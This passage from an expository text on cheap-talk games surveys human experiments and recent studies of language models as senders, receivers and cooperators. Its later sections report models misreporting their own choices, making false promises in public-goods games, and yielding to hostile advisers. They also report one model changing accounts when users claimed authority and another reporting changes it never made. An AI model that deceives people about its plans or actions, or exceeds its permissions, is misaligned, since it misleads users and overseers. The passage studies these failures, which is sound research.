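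Daniel Wood used data from a game with five states to estimate a model that allows for both explanations. He found that both contributed but limited reasoning mattered more. He also found that adding vague messages, such as "the state is 1, 2 or 3", to the precise ones made communication more informative.

Practice doesn't reliably end over-communication. In Marco Battaglini and Uliana Makarov's experiment, people moved towards equilibrium as they gained experience. William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon gave each agent two principals whose biases were secret, and exaggeration grew from round to round until communication broke down. In other experiments, though, people still departed from equilibrium at the end.

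### Agents who obey when they shouldn't

The most stubborn case comes from an experiment by Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle in which the messages were recommended actions. Players spent 20 rounds on a game of common interest, then 40 rounds on a game with some conflict. Blume, Lai and Lim illustrate the conflict in one version with the simpler game below. The two states are equally likely, and each cell gives the principal's payoff and then the agent's.

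| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Second | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In the only equilibrium outcome, the agent always takes action 3. The principal would like to say "do 1" in the first state and "do 3" in the second. But "do 3" would reveal the second state, and the agent would take action 2, the worst outcome for the principal. She would do better to say "do 1" in the second state too, so the agent could not rely on that instruction.

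In the last five of the 40 rounds, principals in the first state always got their favourite action, which no equilibrium allows. Principals in the second state often imitated those in the first, but they also often openly recommended their own favourite action, which revealed the state. The experimenters described agents as showing "sucker behaviour" because they kept obeying these recommendations even though another action would have paid them more in that state.

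The name is a little harsh. In the table, an agent who hears "do 3" and obeys does get 2 when it could have had 3. But if it always obeys, the principal has no reason to pretend. In the second state, asking for action 3 gets her 2, while giving the instruction she would give in the first state would get her only 1. Both sides then average 2.5, compared with 2 in equilibrium. Obedience helps both sides because it makes the instructions informative, as it did with the team leader who promised to build whatever the manager asked for, although these agents had promised nothing.

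Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz set up a market in which trusting sellers cost buyers money. Sellers knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality, and buyers made offers after hearing the seller's claim about it. In theory, buyers should have ignored these claims, and there should have been no trade. But buyers believed exaggerated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth to them. More assets were sold than when sellers could not talk, which was efficient because each asset was worth more to a buyer than to its seller. The extra sales happened because buyers were credulous, and honest information contributed little.

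### Language models as principals

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the manager's side of the plant problem in abstract form. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B answer without a separate stage of reasoning, while GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3 are reasoning models. In each of 39,569 calls, a model received the state, its bias and both sides' payoffs, and wrote a short message. A statistical program played the agent. It used a sample of each model's messages to learn how they related to the state, then estimated the state from each of the remaining messages.

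The table shows how much the messages revealed about which twentieth of the range contained the state, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers.

| Bias | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
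| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

Like people, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but still much more than any equilibrium allows. They typically reported the state plus their bias, so with a state of 0.30 and a bias of 0.12, a model would write 0.42. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

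A level 1 principal would exaggerate in this way to an agent who takes her literally. The statistical agent instead learned to subtract the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating, and each lost about b².

In a further test, when the researchers told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has, the reasoning models often stated one of its intervals correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The other four models almost never did. An early version of the analysis missed this entirely because it read messages such as "Interval 7" as the number 7. The researchers noticed the mistake when they checked the wording of the messages.

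To test whether the models had worked out the equilibrium, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave them a false hint that specified two more intervals than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the true intervals in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, but no other model did so in more than about 2 per cent. GPT-5.5, for instance, used the false number in labels like "Interval 9". Even Gemini's result may reflect memory as much as calculation, since the formula for the intervals is standard and very likely in its training data.

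The correct hint raised the models' own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because the statistical agent adjusts to whatever rule a model follows. This puts the model in much the same position as a manager who can promise how she will talk, and full honesty is best for her. The models disclosed far more than equilibrium allows when nobody asked them to be vague, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would be as open with an agent whose way of reading messages was fixed in advance, where a bigger exaggeration would have worked.

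### When models misreport their own plans

Language models are less open about what they themselves will do. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models in games where two players each choose A or B. The model chose first, then wrote a message to the other player, who hadn't yet chosen. The basic instructions didn't mention deception. The models were three versions of Claude 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, two GPT-OSS models, two Llama 3 models, Mixtral, Mistral Small, Magistral Small, two Qwen 3 models and four Gemma 3 models, all well behind today's best.

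Every model misreported its choice in some conditions. The main game was pure conflict, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Eleven of the 18 models misreported significantly more often in this game than in one where every payoff was zero. Eleven also misreported more often in the main game than when the other player had already chosen and the message could change nothing. After a correction for the number of comparisons, four models still showed a clear effect of the payoffs: Claude 3 Opus, Gemma 3 12B, Magistral Small and the reasoning version of Qwen 3.

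The highest rates of misreporting were around 50 per cent, the rate expected of a perfectly strategic player. If a player always misreported, the other could reverse its messages. Models that scored better on two separate reasoning tests tended to adjust their misreporting more to the situation, though this is only a correlation across 17 models.

Taylor and Bergen also used a stag hunt, like the game between Artemis and Calliope. The models had to choose an action before they wrote their messages, the order in which announcements helped students least in Charness's experiment. In 244 cases, a model announced the cooperative action (stag) after choosing the safe one (rabbits), which is the false announcement Aumann expected. The reverse happened in only 66 cases.

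A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misreporting in eight models. It eliminated misreporting in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misreported at a fairly high rate.

### Language models as agents

The evidence on whether language models follow instructions sensibly is thin. Hardly any experiments test the obedience condition directly, which requires telling a model the odds of each state and the principal's payoffs, then giving it an instruction it is free to ignore. Most recent tests leave the model to guess whether the other side means well, or measure what it believes instead of what it does.

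*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closest to the game in this respect. One model knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and describes them to another model, the agent, which then has to estimate them all. The informed model wants the agent to estimate some facts accurately and overestimate others, and both models know this. Up to half of the facts are checkable, but the agent can check only a few of those, and each check lowers its payoff. The table gives each language model's average payoff in each role.

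| Model | As principal | As agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are better senders are generally worse receivers. The table supports this for Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-4.1 mini was poor in both roles and GPT-5-mini was good in both. Five models are too few to establish a general rule.

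GPT-5-mini was among the most sceptical agents. Weighted by importance, it rejected claims about 56 per cent of the facts, including true claims about 22 per cent of the facts. Roughly four in ten of its rejections were therefore mistaken, yet it earned the highest average payoff of any agent. An agent can do well by doubting much of what a biased principal says, even if some of the doubts are wrong.

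The researchers then turned the game into pure cheap talk by removing all checks and letting the principal make claims for free. Grok 4.1 Fast played the principal and GPT-5-mini the agent. Grok lied and exaggerated much more, while GPT-5-mini doubted more and estimated less accurately. When the agent could instead see the truth about anything the principal mentioned, its estimates were the most accurate, and Grok switched to omitting unfavourable information.

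### Advice from a friend or an enemy

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a case more like the contractor problem, in which the agent doesn't know whether its adviser is on its side. Six models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best offer among listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security hole. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 played the adviser, which knew the right answer and had instructions either to help or to mislead. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

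Without advice, the models succeeded about 71 per cent of the time. Helpful advice raised this by about 20 percentage points, and hostile advice lowered it by about 41. With a gain (g) of 20 and a loss (l) of 41, the threshold from the contractor problem, l/(g + l), is about two in three, so listening to the adviser is worthwhile only if the adviser is at least that likely to be friendly. Results varied widely around these averages, however. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites but only 10 on the code, though there were only four website tasks.

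When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate a suggested action before taking it, all six rated helpful suggestions above zero on average and harmful ones below, but they didn't reliably act on these ratings. The researchers therefore built a program around the model that uses its ratings to keep a running estimate of how useful the adviser is, and compares this estimate with how well the model does alone. The program brought performance under hostile advice back to about the level without advice, and kept most of the benefit of good advice. But each adviser was either helpful or hostile throughout a task. An enemy like the one in Sobel's model, who gives good advice until the stakes are high enough, would be a harder test.

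Robinson and colleagues also cite Wu and others (2025), who examined whether models take account of a speaker's incentives. The models did so very well in controlled settings, but less well with realistic material such as online advertisements.

### Being sceptical and being right

Making a model more sceptical doesn't necessarily make it better at deciding whom to believe. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate the two. They had simulated users dispute a model's answers, sometimes when the model was wrong and sometimes when it was right. If H is the share of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong, its ability to discriminate is

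d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose one model gives way 90 per cent of the time when the user is right and 70 per cent when the user is wrong. Another gives way 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The second looks far more robust, but d′ is about 0.76 for both. It is more stubborn and no better at telling a correction from a manipulation.

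Researchers tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3. Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Citing a source the model couldn't check made five of the seven more willing to give way, and four of them worse at discriminating. Stronger wording made little difference. Telling models to change an answer only on verifiable evidence mostly affected how readily they gave way, and improved discrimination in only one of them.

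In a second study, the same models worked as customer-support agents. They were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed that the user's identity had been verified. Five of the models never broke this rule, including some that readily gave up correct answers under pressure. Ministral 3B broke it mainly when users claimed authority, and Ministral 8B reported changes that it hadn't made. So a model that gives up correct answers under pressure may still refuse to take a forbidden action. One plausible reason is that the agents could check for the system message instead of judging whether to believe the user.

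Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, study how models combine a message with what they already think of its source. They used Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly wolves. They stopped recorded games just before one player cast suspicion on another, and asked a model on the village side how much it suspected both players. Then they showed it the message and asked how its view had changed, on a scale from −3 (more likely a villager) to +3 (more likely a wolf). They tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, from 1 to 120 billion parameters, using 1,224 messages. The table shows the average change in suspicion of the accused player.

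| Model's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser is a villager | Accuser is a wolf | Accuser is a wolf, largest models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.12 |

In the first row, models believed trusted wolves as readily as trusted villagers. Yang and colleagues present this as a failure, but a model that has mistaken a wolf for a villager can hardly be expected to doubt what that player says next. The last row, which covers accusations from likely wolves, is more informative. Such an accusation is, if anything, a reason to think the accused is a villager. Smaller models still became more suspicious of the accused, while those with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the accused and grew more suspicious of the accuser. Larger models were therefore better at using distrust they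 already had. The study included no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and reminding each model of its earlier view may have influenced its answer.

### Promises and threats among models

In the remaining experiments, nobody has private information about a state, and the messages are promises or requests about what the players themselves will do. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put language models into groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every model received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent and was then split equally, so each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.32 to the model that gave it.

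In groups made up of a single model, 59 per cent of choices were cooperative without communication and 92 per cent with public messages. Giving even one token counted as cooperating, but the amounts given also rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, doubled its contribution from 10 tokens to 20. When models could send only private messages, the average cooperation rate was 70 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 31.5 per cent of the time, down from 55.5 per cent without communication. When Qwen Plus could send both public and private messages, it cooperated 62 per cent of the time, and about a fifth of its promises were false. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 were also tested.

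Some groups had a manager who could see what each member gave and take tokens from those who gave little. Grok 3 cooperated in 16 per cent of choices without a manager and in 100 per cent with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the threat of punishment, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because only the groups with a manager could talk. In their separate experiment, talk alone raised Grok 3's cooperation to 95 per cent. Qwen Plus cooperated 56 to 76 per cent of the time under a manager, about the same as with talk alone. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from talk rather than the threat of punishment.

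Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested whether messages make play steadier. Four small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) each played a copy of itself for ten rounds in four games, which ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to one with hardly any conflict. Without messages, players switched actions between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time. When each player could send one sentence before every round, this fell to 18.9 per cent. Of 96 combinations of model, game and background story, 71 became significantly steadier and five less steady, all five in stories about teams or social life. Players also chose the cooperative action more often, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, on a scale from 0 to 5.

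Much of the effect comes from two models that played badly in silence. Without messages, Qwen and Granite switched actions more than 90 per cent of the time. In the game with the least conflict, one action is better whatever the other player does, yet in 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen models both players switched back and forth in every round. With messages, switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 73 for Granite, but by only 14 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon, which had been steadier to begin with. The players need not have learned anything from each other's words for this to happen. When the researchers replayed Qwen's games with different messages, they found that messages made each choice more definite and the odds of each action steadier from round to round.

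An earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), measured how smoothly average cooperation moved over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Messages made the path smoother for most combinations of model and story, even though players were told that messages weren't binding and to treat them with caution. The gains were again largest for the most erratic players. With a business story, Qwen's typical deviation from a smooth path fell from 0.41 to less than 0.01, while Falcon's play did not change significantly in the team and social stories.
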